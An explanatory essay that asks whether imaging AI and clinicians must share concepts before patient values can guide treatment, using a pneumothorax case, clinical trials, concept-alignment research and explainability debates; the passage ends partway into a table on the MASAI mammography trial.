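# Must diagnostic AI and clinicians agree on image findings before patient values can guide a decision?

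## How an image finding becomes a choice for a patient

Diagnostic AI in medical imaging is software that takes a radiograph, scan or photograph of the body and returns information about disease, such as a label, a probability, an outlined region or sometimes a written report. Developers usually train it on large collections of images already labeled with a diagnosis. Its output rarely determines what happens next. A clinician considers it alongside the image and the patient's condition, and then the clinician and patient decide what to do based on medical considerations and what the patient cares about.

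In AI alignment research, value alignment is the match between what a system pursues or recommends and what people value. Some researchers hold that it first requires concept alignment, meaning that the system's concepts match the ones people use to express their values. In imaging, that would mean that the model and the clinician must agree on what counts as a collapsed lung, for example, before the patient's wishes can guide treatment. A second view is that a model's tested accuracy is enough, whatever its concepts. A third is that we should start from the patient's values and work back to what the image has to show. All three are claims about the steps between an image and a choice, so it helps to follow one case through those steps.

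### A first collapsed lung

Suppose a 26-year-old man comes to an emergency department with mild chest pain and slight breathlessness. His blood pressure and oxygen level are normal, and he has never had lung disease. His chest radiograph shows a left pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall. Clinicians call it spontaneous because no injury or medical procedure caused it, and primary because they know of no underlying lung disease.

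He has four realistic options. The clinicians can monitor him while his body absorbs the air. They can draw the air out with a needle and syringe. They can fit a small drain with a one-way valve, which he wears home. Or they can put a tube through the chest wall, connect it to an underwater seal and keep him in hospital until the lung re-expands. British practice mostly reserves surgery for second episodes, leaks that will not close, and people such as divers and pilots.

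*Trends in incidence of pneumothorax in England* recounts that British guidance from 2010 recommended a needle or drain for patients with a large pneumothorax. Roberts, Rahman and colleagues (2022) dropped that rule in *British Thoracic Society Guideline for pleural disease*, which clinicians call the 2023 guideline after its print date. Size still determines whether a clinician can safely insert a needle or tube, but it is no longer a reason to do so. The British Thoracic Society flowchart has the clinician check for symptoms, for enough air to reach safely (generally a gap of 2 cm or more on the radiograph), and for high-risk characteristics: failing circulation, significantly low oxygen, air on both sides, blood in the chest, underlying lung disease, or an age of 50 or more with a significant smoking history. It also includes the question "What is the patient's main priority?", which cannot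 be answered from a radiograph. The possible answers are avoiding a procedure, rapid relief with a portable device, and rapid relief with short-term drainage.

Hospitals can now audit the share of patients with a primary spontaneous pneumothorax who receive clinically appropriate treatment according to their preference, a measure that *British Thoracic Society Quality Standard for Pleural Disease* (Roberts, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) proposes. The table below shows which options the standard matches to each patient priority, alongside figures from the guideline's evidence review.

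| Option | Compared with a chest drain or standard care | Priority it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Shorter hospital stay; recurrence in 111 per 1,000 against 179; fewer complications | Avoiding a procedure, with few or no symptoms |
| Portable device | Stay 3.5 days shorter; no difference in recurrence | Relief of symptoms without admission, given good support at home and a clinic for follow-up |
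| Needle aspiration | Stay 2.6 days shorter; further procedures in 626 per 1,000 against 240; no difference in recurrence | Relief of symptoms, where watching or a portable device is unsuitable |
| Chest drain | (the comparison) | The same as for the needle; usually necessary for high-risk patients |

Much of this evidence is weak. The guideline group had moderate confidence in the shorter stay with a portable device, but very low confidence in the figures for recurrence and repeat procedures. It graded all its recommendations on first treatment as "conditional". Roberts and colleagues use that grade when benefits and risks are closely balanced or patients' values are uncertain, and they state that it means clinicians should help patients decide according to their own values and preferences.

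### What the trial of waiting found

The main evidence for observing a large pneumothorax comes from a trial that Brown (2020) led at 39 hospitals in Australia and New Zealand. The trial randomised 316 patients aged 14 to 50 with a first, moderate-to-large primary spontaneous pneumothorax on one side, assigning 154 to an immediate chest tube and 162 to observation. Patients in the observation group were watched for at least four hours, then went home if they could walk comfortably and needed no oxygen. In that group, 137 patients (84.6%) never had a procedure. The lung had fully re-expanded within eight weeks in 118 of 125 patients in the observation group (94.4%) and 129 of 131 in the tube group (98.5%).

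The gap is 4.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.6 points worse to 0.5 points better. The investigators had decided in advance to accept anything up to 9 points worse. That margin came from a committee of respiratory and emergency physicians, not from an earlier study. The committee reasoned that a 90% success rate would be acceptable to doctors and patients, so the trial's main conclusion depends partly on a judgement about what people will accept.

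The main result is fragile because the analysis left out sixty patients with missing data, some of whom had their eight-week visit a few days late. When the investigators counted the late visits as failures, re-expansion fell to 82.5% with watching and 93.5% with a tube, a gap of 11 points, well outside the margin. The other outcomes mostly favoured watching. The pneumothorax came back within a year in 8.8% of watched patients and 16.8% of those given a tube, serious adverse events occurred in 3.7% against 12.3%, and the mean hospital stay was 1.6 days against 6.1. Lungs took longer to re-expand with watching (a median of 30 days against 16), but symptoms cleared in about two weeks in both groups.

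These numbers apply reasonably well to the man of 26. According to *Trends in incidence of pneumothorax in England*, critics object that the trial turned away a great many patients and that those it enrolled had mild symptoms. Both points are fair, since the investigators assessed 2,637 people to enrol 316, and average pain at entry was a little over 2 on a scale of 10. The numbers would be a poorer guide for somebody in real distress. They also compare waiting with inserting a tube, not with using a needle or a portable device.

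### Six steps, and where AI can enter

The case runs through six steps. The *image* is the radiograph. The *finding* is what a clinician reports seeing in it, here the edge of the lung as a thin line with no lung markings beyond it. The *diagnosis* also uses information that is not in the film. "Primary" depends on the man's history, and the guideline lets clinicians class a smoker over 50 as having the secondary kind. If the film is unclear, the diagnosis is a probability instead of a label. The *options* depend on the diagnosis, how stable he is and what the hospital can offer, since a portable device is little use if no clinic can review it. His *values* are what he wants from treatment and what he would rather avoid. The *choice* is the plan that he and the clinician settle on.

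AI can enter at every one of these steps. Software can move a suspicious film to the front of the radiologist's queue before anyone has looked at it. It can also outline the lung edge or give a probability of pneumothorax, which are the usual tasks of diagnostic imaging tools. In *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026) list systems used in later steps to estimate outcomes, rank options, write explanations, document the consultation, or infer a patient's preferences from data. They propose that the AI's role is large enough to tell the patient about if someone used its output as a reason to select, exclude or prioritise an option, or to set the urgency of care. Software that reorders the radiologist's queue would pass that test because it affects urgency, even though its output doesn't refer to treatment.

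Di Palma and colleagues argue that predicting a patient's outcome does not determine what the patient should do, and that an inferred preference must not replace the patient's own account while the patient can give one. They cite a review of 67 studies of AI for patient values, in which many tools predicted preferences but few helped people work out their own. Their framework is a proposal based on 21 sources that a single author coded, and it has not yet been tested in clinics.

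### Shared decision-making

A clinician who asks about the patient's main priority is relying on the idea of shared decision-making. Cathy Charles, Amiram Gafni and Tim Whelan gave the classic definition in 1997. On their account, at least the clinician and the patient take part, and both share information, take steps towards a consensus on the preferred treatment, and agree on the treatment to carry out. This excludes doctors who decide alone and tell the patient afterwards, as well as doctors who recite the facts and leave the patient to decide alone.

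Glyn Elwyn and colleagues turned the idea into the three-talk model, a conversation that clinicians can learn, and revised it in 2017. In *team talk*, the clinician explains that there is a choice to make, offers support and asks about the patient's goals. In *option talk*, the clinician and patient compare the alternatives, with the risks given in plain numbers. In *decision talk*, they arrive at a plan that reflects the patient's informed preferences and draws on the clinician's experience.

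For the man with the collapsed lung, team talk begins when the clinician tells him that a drain is one of several options. Option talk would cover the chance that a needle fails and he needs a second procedure, and that an untreated lung may take weeks to re-expand. In decision talk, he might say that he dreads a tube in his chest and can live with a dull ache for two weeks. Another man with an identical radiograph might want relief from the ache that night. For a third who dives for a living, surgery after a first episode becomes a serious option, because the guideline discourages patients from ever scuba diving again after a pneumothorax unless they have had a secure preventive operation.

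Macri and Roberts (2023), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Care*, divide the conversation with the patient into four parts, drawn from existing guides for serious illness and advance care planning: making sure the patient understands the illness, exploring the patient's values, reviewing every clinically appropriate option, and deciding which option best respects those values. The image finding is part of the first step. If software read the film, the patient's understanding rests partly on the software, and the paper reports that patients want reassurance that a radiologist will look at the image and confirm the AI's conclusion.

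### Findings, concepts and features

A finding is specific to one report about one image. The *clinical concept* is the category that the finding names, together with the visual evidence that clinicians accept for it. For pneumothorax, that evidence is a visible lung edge with no lung markings beyond it. A fold of skin pressed against the detector can produce a similar edge. Understanding the concept includes knowing how to tell the two apart, for instance by noticing that the fold's line continues past the rib cage.

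A *model feature* is a pattern inside a trained model that responds to something in the image and affects the output. One feature might respond to thin curved lines near the ribs. Nobody has to design or name it, and it may respond to skin folds as readily as to lung edges. A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being evidence of the disease. An example is a feature that responds to chest drains, which clinicians insert after the pneumothorax has been found.

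Four measures describe how well a tool performs, and none of them refers to its features. In an invented example, a tool reads 1,000 radiographs, 100 of which show a pneumothorax, and flags 90 of those 100. Its *sensitivity*, the share of diseased cases it flags, is 90%. It also flags 45 of the 900 radiographs without a pneumothorax, so its *specificity*, the share of healthy cases it leaves unflagged, is 95%. Two-thirds of its flags are correct. If only 20 of the 1,000 radiographs showed a pneumothorax, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 18 correct flags and 49 false alarms, and only about a quarter of the flags would be correct.

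Both figures depend on the score at which the tool raises a flag. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that the tool scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, suppose three films with a pneumothorax score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two without score 0.5 and 0.2. The diseased film scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one diseased and one healthy film, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

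*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among films that score 0.2, about one in five should show a pneumothorax. A tool can rank films perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. If a calibrated tool's scores were all halved, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but a clinician would read 10% where the true figure is 20%. That error matters when someone acts on the number, because the probability at which treatment becomes worthwhile depends on how the patient weighs having an unnecessary procedure against missing a necessary one.

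### Three levels of agreement

"The AI and the radiologist agree" can mean three different things.

They may agree *in words*, with both using the term "pneumothorax". This is easy to achieve, since a developer can attach the word to any output, but even experts who use the same word may mean different things by it. For example, they define a "large" pneumothorax differently. Brown and colleagues enrolled patients only if the gaps between lung and chest wall, measured at several points, added up to more than 6 cm. The French guideline, *SPLF/SMFU/SRLF/SFAR/SFCTCV Guidelines for the management of patients with primary spontaneous pneumothorax*, suggests calling a pneumothorax large when a rim of air is visible along the whole side of the lung and measures at least 2 cm at the hilum, the point where the airways and vessels enter. A pneumothorax with a wide gap at the top of the chest and almost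 none at the side could therefore be large by Brown and colleagues' measure but not by the French one.

Agreement *in verdicts* means applying the term to the same cases. The trial measured this between two groups of humans. The clinicians who treated the patients judged from radiographs whether each lung had fully re-expanded at eight weeks, and two radiologists who did not know which treatment each patient had received judged the same radiographs. Of 239 radiographs, the clinicians called 237 resolved and the radiologists 223, so the two groups disagreed on at least 14 even though they used the same word. Brown and colleagues regard this as a bias in favour of the chest tube, because the clinicians were more willing to call the lung resolved in patients who had had one.

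Agreement *in evidence* means applying the term because of the same visual signs. Matching verdicts alone cannot establish it. A model and a radiologist could give the same answer on every film in a test set even if the radiologist relied on the lung edge and the model relied on a marker that the emergency department prints on its films. At a hospital with other markers, their verdicts might differ. The published counts for the trial's 14 films also don't show whether the radiologists saw a thin rim of air that the clinicians had missed, or whether both groups saw it and only the clinicians were willing to call the lung resolved.

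Such a disagreement affects the patient only when a decision depends on the disputed word. Brown and colleagues think that a small remaining pneumothorax probably matters only for air travel. Under the British guideline, patients should not take commercial flights until seven days after a radiograph confirms full resolution. A patient with one of those 14 films who asked whether he could fly would get a different answer from his clinician than from the radiologists.

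## The view that concepts must be agreed before values

A radiologist and an emergency doctor may disagree about a thin rim of air, but each knows roughly what the other means by a pneumothorax. Nobody can take that for granted with an AI system. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that "before we can even attempt" to align values, people and AI systems have to align the concepts they use to understand the world. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) had already expressed the idea mathematically and tested it on simulated walkers in mazes and on 100 people. Neither paper is about medical imaging, and parts of the argument do not apply in a hospital.

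### Why sharing a word is not enough

Rane and colleagues (2024) borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist is trying to translate an unknown language. A native speaker says "gavagai" and points to a rabbit in the grass. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached rabbit part" or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and each of these fits everything the linguist can observe. Seeing more rabbits wouldn't settle the meaning, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached parts of one. The linguist and the speaker could use the same words and make the same judgments every time and still mean different things. Rane and colleagues conclude that fluent language from a system like ChatGPT doesn't establish that it shares our concepts.

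Another of their examples shows why this matters for values. Young children who watch someone pour equal amounts of juice into a tall glass and a short one believe the tall glass holds more. A child and an adult may both want to share the juice fairly and still be unable to agree on what is fair, because the child lacks the concept of volume that the adult uses to apply this shared value.

In 2016, Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin built an image classifier that attached the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. They planted the flaw on purpose, by choosing training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow, so the example shows that this can happen but not how often it does. If a farmer used this classifier as an alarm to keep wolves off his land, it would go off at every snowfall and fail when a wolf crossed a green field. The farmer would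 have stated his wishes clearly, but the classifier would be applying the word "wolf" to snow. A model that responds to chest drains instead of collapsed lungs would have the same defect.

Quine's argument is broader than Rane and colleagues need, because it applies just as well to two radiologists, or to a doctor and a patient, who mostly manage to understand each other. Rane and colleagues answer that people share bodies and experiences, so they can assume more about each other than about a machine. They also set a practical goal for AI, which is to converse with people as well as people converse with each other. This goal seems sensible, but it means that concepts needn't match exactly. Two people can talk about apples even if one thinks of a sweet red apple and the other of a sour green one. How closely concepts have to match then depends on what people want to use them for.

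### Working out what someone wants from what they do

The 2023 paper is about how a machine could learn a person's values by watching the person. It opens with the example of someone standing in a bike lane. If she doesn't know what a bike lane is, she is just waiting to cross, but an observer who assumes she knows might conclude that she is trying to get hit by a bicycle.

The standard method for this kind of learning is inverse reinforcement learning. The program starts with a list of candidate reward functions, each of which assigns numbers to outcomes according to how much the person might want them. For every candidate, it calculates how somebody with those wants would act, allowing for some error. It then raises the probability of the candidates that make the observed path likely. In symbols, where R is the reward function:

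P(R | path) ∝ P(path | R) × P(R)

The weak point is the calculation of how somebody would act. It assumes that the person plans with a correct picture of the task, and people often don't. Mark Ho, one of the paper's authors, had earlier proposed that people plan with a *construal*, a simplified picture that leaves out details to save effort. Rane and colleagues therefore have the program estimate the construal, C, along with the reward:

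P(R, C | path) ∝ P(path | R, C) × P(R, C)

One example offered for this view is Alice, who wants coffee and strongly prefers a family bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that can be reached only through a building. The building is unlocked, but Alice doesn't know that, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the city would conclude that she likes fast food.

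The two methods differ in the following example, which uses invented numbers. An observer watches Alice on three mornings, each in a different district. In two districts, the bakery is in a closed courtyard, and she goes to the fast-food place. In the third, the bakery is on an open street, and she goes there. Suppose that each morning she has a 0.95 probability of going to the place she likes best among those she thinks she can reach. The observer starts by treating four possibilities as equally likely.

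| Alice prefers | Knows the buildings are unlocked | Chance of the three walks | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.002 | 0.25% |
| Bakery | No | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857 | 90.25% |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.045 | 4.75% |
| Fast food | No | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.045 | 4.75% |

The joint method gives a probability of 90.5% that Alice prefers the bakery. The standard method uses only the two "yes" rows and gives 5%, a very confident but wrong estimate. Observing her in more courtyards would push it even lower.

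However, the joint method needs varied evidence. After a single courtyard walk, it would give the bakery a probability of only 34%, because a woman who prefers fast food takes the same route as one who doesn't know about the unlocked building.

### How much a wrong picture can cost

To show how serious the error can be, Rane and colleagues borrow a result from Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*. It concerned a learner that watches an expert in a different environment, such as a car with different handling. Rane and colleagues substitute the person's construal for the expert's environment. The result limits how far apart two programs can end up on the real task, if one takes the construal into account and the other doesn't:

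gap ≤ γ × Rmax × d / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount, the weight of a reward one step from now relative to the same reward now. Rmax is the largest reward, in absolute size, available at any step. The mismatch, d, is the total difference between the true probabilities of what happens next and the probabilities the person plans with, at the step where they differ most. If a step always works but the person thinks it fails one time in twenty, the probabilities differ by 0.05 for success and 0.05 for failure, so d is 0.1.

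With a discount of 0.9, a maximum reward of 1 and a mismatch of 0.1, the limit on the loss is 0.9 × 1 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 9. A policy that earned the maximum reward at every step forever would be worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, so in theory this small mismatch could lose up to 90% of the maximum value.

But this is an upper bound. The loss can't exceed 9, but it could be zero. Viano and colleagues give an example in which it is much smaller. An expert can head for a good end state, worth 1 per step, or a bad one, worth −1. In the expert's world, the move towards the good state fails one time in twenty. The learner tries to reproduce how often the expert ends up in each state. In the learner's world the move never fails, so the learner can only match the expert's record by deliberately choosing the bad state one time in twenty. With the same discount and mismatch as before, the learner's policy is worth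 8.1 and an ideal one would be worth 9, so the loss is 0.9, a tenth of the bound.

The formula is uninformative for large misunderstandings. Someone who mistakes an unlocked door for a wall has a mismatch of 2, the maximum, which gives a bound of 180, even though no two policies in this setting could differ by more than 20. The bakery case is this kind of misunderstanding, so the evidence that it does harm has to come from the simulations.

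### The mazes and the 100 people

Rane and colleagues represented Alice's city as grids. Blue blocks of nine squares were obstacles, but some contained lighter squares, called notches, that a walker could pass through. Each grid had a pink goal and a yellow goal. The simulated walkers differed in which goal they preferred and in whether they understood notches, which made four scenarios, each run on three grids.

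Both methods did well when the walker understood notches. The hard scenario was a walker who preferred pink but didn't understand notches, and so could reach the pink goal on only one of the three grids. The reward-only method assigned a high probability to this walker preferring yellow, while the joint method correctly identified pink.

The researchers then showed replays of the same walks to 100 people and asked whether each walker had realised that notches were passable and whether the walker preferred pink. In the hard scenario, 70% identified the preference correctly, compared with 98 to 99% in the other three. Participants' preference judgements correlated at 0.970 with the joint method's and at 0.757 with the reward-only method's.

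Those correlations rest on only four data points, one per scenario, so they are weak evidence that people reason as the joint method does. The percentages are more persuasive, but the instructions had already told participants that walkers might overlook notches and that each would choose the preferred goal if it seemed reachable. People can evidently use that hint, although three in ten still went wrong in the hard case. The results don't show whether people would think of it unprompted. Rane and colleagues also acknowledge that they hard-coded the one feature that walkers could miss, and that real situations have countless such features.

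The study shows that a learner can be badly wrong about someone's values because it misunderstands how that person sees the situation, and that observing more behaviour of the same kind won't necessarily correct the error.

### The argument in medicine

The best medical case for agreement on concepts comes from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch. Their paper, *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, assumes that some AI systems will eventually diagnose more accurately than any human expert. Clinicians would then have a duty to follow them, other things being equal, as a general practitioner follows a specialist's reading of a scan. But if the system is a deep neural network, its answer may depend on millions of learned numbers, and even its designers can't explain why it gave that answer for that patient. In patient-centred medicine, clinician and patient should share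 information and have a "shared mind", meaning that both understand the symptoms and how they bear on the diagnosis and treatment. A clinician who follows the system lacks this understanding and so can't share it with the patient.

Bjerring and Busch imagine a patient named Mary. A network gives her a 92% chance of developing an aggressive breast cancer. When she asks why her risk is so high, her doctor can tell her only that the system is very reliable. In another version, the network ranks removing both breasts well above the hormone treatment she would prefer. Her doctor can describe the side effects of each but can't explain why her preferred treatment scored so low. Bjerring and Busch argue that Mary therefore can't make an informed decision.

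This shows how a gap between a model and a clinician can affect the patient. But Mary's case is harder than most cases involving image findings, because her network combines hundreds of variables from medical records. The man with the collapsed lung can look at his own radiograph while the clinician traces the edge of the lung. If they can both see it, he understands his diagnosis about as well as he would have without the software. The argument is strong when software reports a finding that the clinician can't see in the image.

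Bjerring and Busch also answer Alex John London's objection that doctors already prescribe treatments whose workings nobody understands. They reply that a doctor can at least tell the patient who took part in the drug's trials and how large the effect was, whereas a network's output might reflect a mix of coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy. This reply isn't very convincing for an imaging tool, because a hospital can give patients the same sort of information about whose radiographs the developers tested the tool on and how often it was wrong. Gerdes similarly argues in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare* that rigorous validation can do much to provide the explainability that patients and physicians need for their autonomy.

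In *Critical Engagement*, Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025) look at what an explanation does for the clinician. In critical engagement, a practitioner finds out why a model made its recommendation, considers how those reasons affect her own view, and then keeps or changes that view. In one of their examples, a doctor favours treatment X but the model recommends Y. She discovers that the model relied partly on the patient's ethnicity and looks into this. She learns of a genetic disposition she had overlooked and changes her mind for a good reason. If the model had been a black box, she would have known only that a system with a better record than hers had made a different recommendation. She could have overruled it and probably done worse, or deferred to it without knowing where she had gone wrong.

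A skin fold on a chest radiograph would pose the same problem. Suppose the software flags a pneumothorax where the clinician sees only a fold. If she can see which line led to the flag, she can check whether it continues past the rib cage. If she has only a score of 0.9, she must decide whether to trust the software's reading or her own.

The explanation has to be accurate to be useful in this way. Lim and colleagues count a secondary model's account as transparency only if it closely matches how the primary model works. They compare software that composes plausible justifications after the fact to a skilled rhetorician whom a doctor hires to defend all her decisions. So the clinician needs to know what evidence the model actually used, and a well-chosen medical term isn't enough. They leave open whether anyone can provide that information for the most accurate models.

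They think transparency is valuable, but that hospitals may reasonably give some of it up for accuracy, and that it may be worth less in emergencies, when there is little time to weigh a model's reasons. This is considerably weaker than the claim that the model and the clinician must agree first. Bjerring and Busch likewise don't think that a black box prevents anyone from learning what the patient values. They treat the software as an aid and leave the discussion of values to the practitioner and the patient.

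### What is different about a clinic

The walkers in the mazes couldn't speak, so a program had to guess what they wanted, whereas a patient can tell the clinician that he dreads a tube in his chest. This removes much of the problem but not all of it, because his answer depends on how he pictures the options. For example, he might ask for a drain because he thinks his lung will never re-expand without one. A clinician who took this as a preference for drains would be making the same mistake as the reward-only method. If she told him that most such lungs re-expand on their own within eight weeks, he might ask to go home instead.

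The argument of Rane and colleagues applies here almost unchanged, but the patient and the clinician are the ones who need to agree, and the concept that needs attention is the patient's idea of what the treatments do. The features inside the imaging software are irrelevant to that agreement.

In the mazes, the observer has the correct map and the walker has a defective one, but when a diagnostic model relies on a shortcut, the clinician has the better concept. Estimating how the clinician sees the image would not repair the model. Somebody has to find out what the model is responding to and either fix the model or stop using it.

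Lorenzini, Ossa and colleagues suggest in *Artificial intelligence and the doctor-patient relationship* that, with AI support, the relationship may no longer be between two parties. In the mazes, one party has values and the other infers them. In imaging, the patient has the values, the clinician asks about them, and the software usually does neither. Suppose the software mistakes a skin fold for a pneumothorax and the clinician fails to notice. She asks the patient about his priorities, he answers sincerely, and she understands him perfectly. He then undergoes a procedure for a condition he doesn't have. The harm comes from a factual error about the image, which a tired radiologist with standard concepts could also have made.

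The mazes are a closer model of software that infers patients' preferences from data. Such a program might record a man who missed two follow-up visits as uninterested in treatment, when he never knew about the appointments. Rane and colleagues give a similar warning about people who don't apply for financial support because they don't know they qualify.

### Whether "before" means first

The work on mazes supports the claim that values depend on concepts, meaning that you can't get the values right if you have the concepts badly wrong. It doesn't support the claim that you must finish with the concepts before you begin on the values, because the joint method estimates the reward and the construal in a single calculation.

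Information about values can help determine what concepts a person has. After Alice's two courtyard mornings, the joint method puts the chance that she doesn't know about the unlocked buildings at 67%. On the remaining morning, she walks to a bakery on an open street. That route has no doors, so on its own the walk is evidence only of what she likes. But it raises the probability that she doesn't know about the buildings to 95%, because if she likes the bakery that much, she would have cut through them on the other two mornings had she known.

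*Concept Alignment* itself fits poorly with a strict view that concepts must be agreed before values are discussed. Rane and colleagues write that people keep refining their concept alignment through interaction, and that AI systems should learn to do so as well. If this refinement takes conversation about real tasks, people will already be talking about what they want while they refine their concepts.

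Some experimental evidence suggests that the dependence is also a matter of degree. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023), a program learned people's moral ratings of 50 short descriptions of actions by choosing among them and receiving feedback. It generalised from one action to another using a language model's judgements of how similar they were. The closer these were to human similarity judgements, the better the program did and the fewer bad actions it chose. In simulations, programs with well-matched judgements did better than a baseline that used no similarity judgements, and programs with badly matched ones did worse.

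Wynn and colleagues accordingly call human-like representations helpful but not sufficient for value alignment. Their results come from averaged ratings by English-speaking internet users in the United States. In one case, when the program had to learn how difficult people found each action, human-like representations gave no significant help with new actions. The researchers suspect this is because difficulty varies so much from person to person. Patients probably also differ widely in how hard they would find a week with a chest tube, so a system could share everyone's general concepts and still have to ask the patient.

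Values can also shape the concepts. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) considers a designer who has to make a poster visually appealing to a five-year-old. If she cares most about clarity, she will understand "appealing" differently than if she cares most about novelty. She and her client may not discover a difference in their understanding until they look at a draft, and they can resolve it then. In this framework, collaborators need "task sufficient" agreement, meaning that their remaining differences don't materially affect the job. The framework comes from existing research and long discussion, and the paper illustrates it with examples instead of testing it on users. The framework is consistent with a review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), which concludes that value alignment is iterative and that people and AI systems adapt to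 each other.

When a patient has a collapsed lung, his wishes can determine which disagreements need settling. Suppose the software measures the gap between lung and chest wall on his radiograph at 2.3 cm and the radiologist measures it at 1.7 cm, on either side of the British 2 cm threshold for a procedure. He can go home with the discrepancy unresolved if he has few symptoms and wants to avoid a procedure, but if he wants relief tonight, the clinician has to resolve it before starting the procedure.

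## The view that tested accuracy is enough

Supporters of the second view think a decision needs a reliable probability of disease and a fair estimate of what happens to people under each option. If good tests have established both, they think nobody has to know what the model was responding to. Similarly, a man may go home to let his lung heal and never learn exactly how large his pneumothorax was.

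### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Alex John London, the philosopher whose objection Bjerring and Busch tried to answer, made this case in 2019. Doctors gave people aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. Lithium has steadied patients' moods for half a century, and researchers still aren't sure why.

London also argues that relying on plausible explanations has hurt patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would leave less cancer to come back, until a series of trials showed that this was false. Researchers stopped a trial of high-dose beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A early because the people taking them had more lung cancer and more deaths than the control group. Because medical theories fail this often, London trusts measured results more than plausible explanations of how a treatment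 works.

The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a model's input changes with the scanner and local habits, whereas a pill is chemically the same in every hospital. London's conditions partly address this problem. He would restrict each system to the specific task on which it has been tested, and he would want far more evidence than a high AUROC on one hospital's archive. He asks for tests on data from varied settings, a search for the conditions in which accuracy breaks down, trials against usual care, and audits after the system is in use.

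A pneumonia example shows why the specific task matters. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. London says the model was right about deaths under usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who can do without intensive care. That seems correct, but somebody has to notice that these are different questions. Researchers noticed here because a simpler model trained on the same data contained a readable rule about asthma.

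The philosopher Juan Manuel Durán and the ethicist Karin Jongsma offer a theory of trust that supports this view. It is a version of reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Their 2021 article *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* applies this idea to software as "computational reliabilism" and lists four kinds of evidence that an algorithm is reliable: formal checks and validation, tests of robustness, a record of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), they add that the list can be extended and has no fixed ranking. They also think that demands for transparency lead to a regress, because a program that explains a model is another algorithm, and somebody has to establish that it is reliable too.

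Even so, Durán and Jongsma expect physicians to understand the input data and its quality, and to judge whether an output is reasonable for the diagnostic procedure. A clinician can't judge whether a pneumothorax flag is reasonable unless "pneumothorax" means roughly the same thing in the software's output as it does to her. Their position therefore still requires some agreement on the meaning of words and on verdicts, but not on evidence.

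### The trouble with explanations

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued that current methods can't explain an AI's output for an individual patient in the way people want. Their main example is the heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most affected the output. A heat map of a chest radiograph might highlight an area that contains a patch of pneumonia, the border of the heart and some texture left by the scanner, without showing which of these mattered. Clinicians tend to assume it was the feature they would have looked for themselves, so the map may reassure them when it shouldn't.

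The same would happen with a skin fold. A bright patch over the upper left chest would cover both the fold and any real lung edge nearby, so the clinician still couldn't tell which line had led to the flag. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore recommend thorough validation in many different populations as the basis for trusting a system. They think explanation methods are more useful to developers, who can look for patterns across many cases.

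This is a strong argument against relying on heat maps, but a weaker one against Lim and colleagues, who already required an explanation to match how the model works. Other critics point out that a very accurate tool doesn't help patients if clinicians misread or ignore its output, so a slightly less accurate tool that clinicians understand might leave patients healthier. London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", and these critics say a preference for accurate black boxes could be one too. Only studies of clinicians using both kinds of tool can show which leaves patients healthier.

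Nils Freyer, Dominik Groß and Myriam Lipprandt reviewed the ethical debate in 2024. Of the 44 papers they reviewed, 17 argued that AI systems supporting clinical decisions must be explainable and 27 argued against a general requirement. Fourteen of the papers argued that the level of explanation should depend on the context. The reviewers sorted the arguments into nine categories in favour and eleven against, and found no clear agreement.

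In 2025, Justin Blackman and Richard Veerapen reviewed the arguments for explainability and found a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every clinical tool that lacks an explanation. They argue that many of these arguments confuse using such a tool with letting it make the decision, or assume that the clinician has no other information. They point out that doctors already diagnose idiopathic conditions, which have no known cause, and that patients can still consent to treatment for them.

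The man with the collapsed lung is nearly an example, since he can choose sensibly among his options even though nobody knows why his lung collapsed. But his clinician can show him the collapse on the film, whereas an unexplained output may come with no such evidence.

### A trial with more than 100,000 women

The best outcome evidence for this view comes from MASAI, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, its investigators randomised 105,934 women at four screening sites in southwest Sweden. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the program marked suspicious areas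 in examinations that scored 8 or more.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers found at screening and the workload in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen.

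| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
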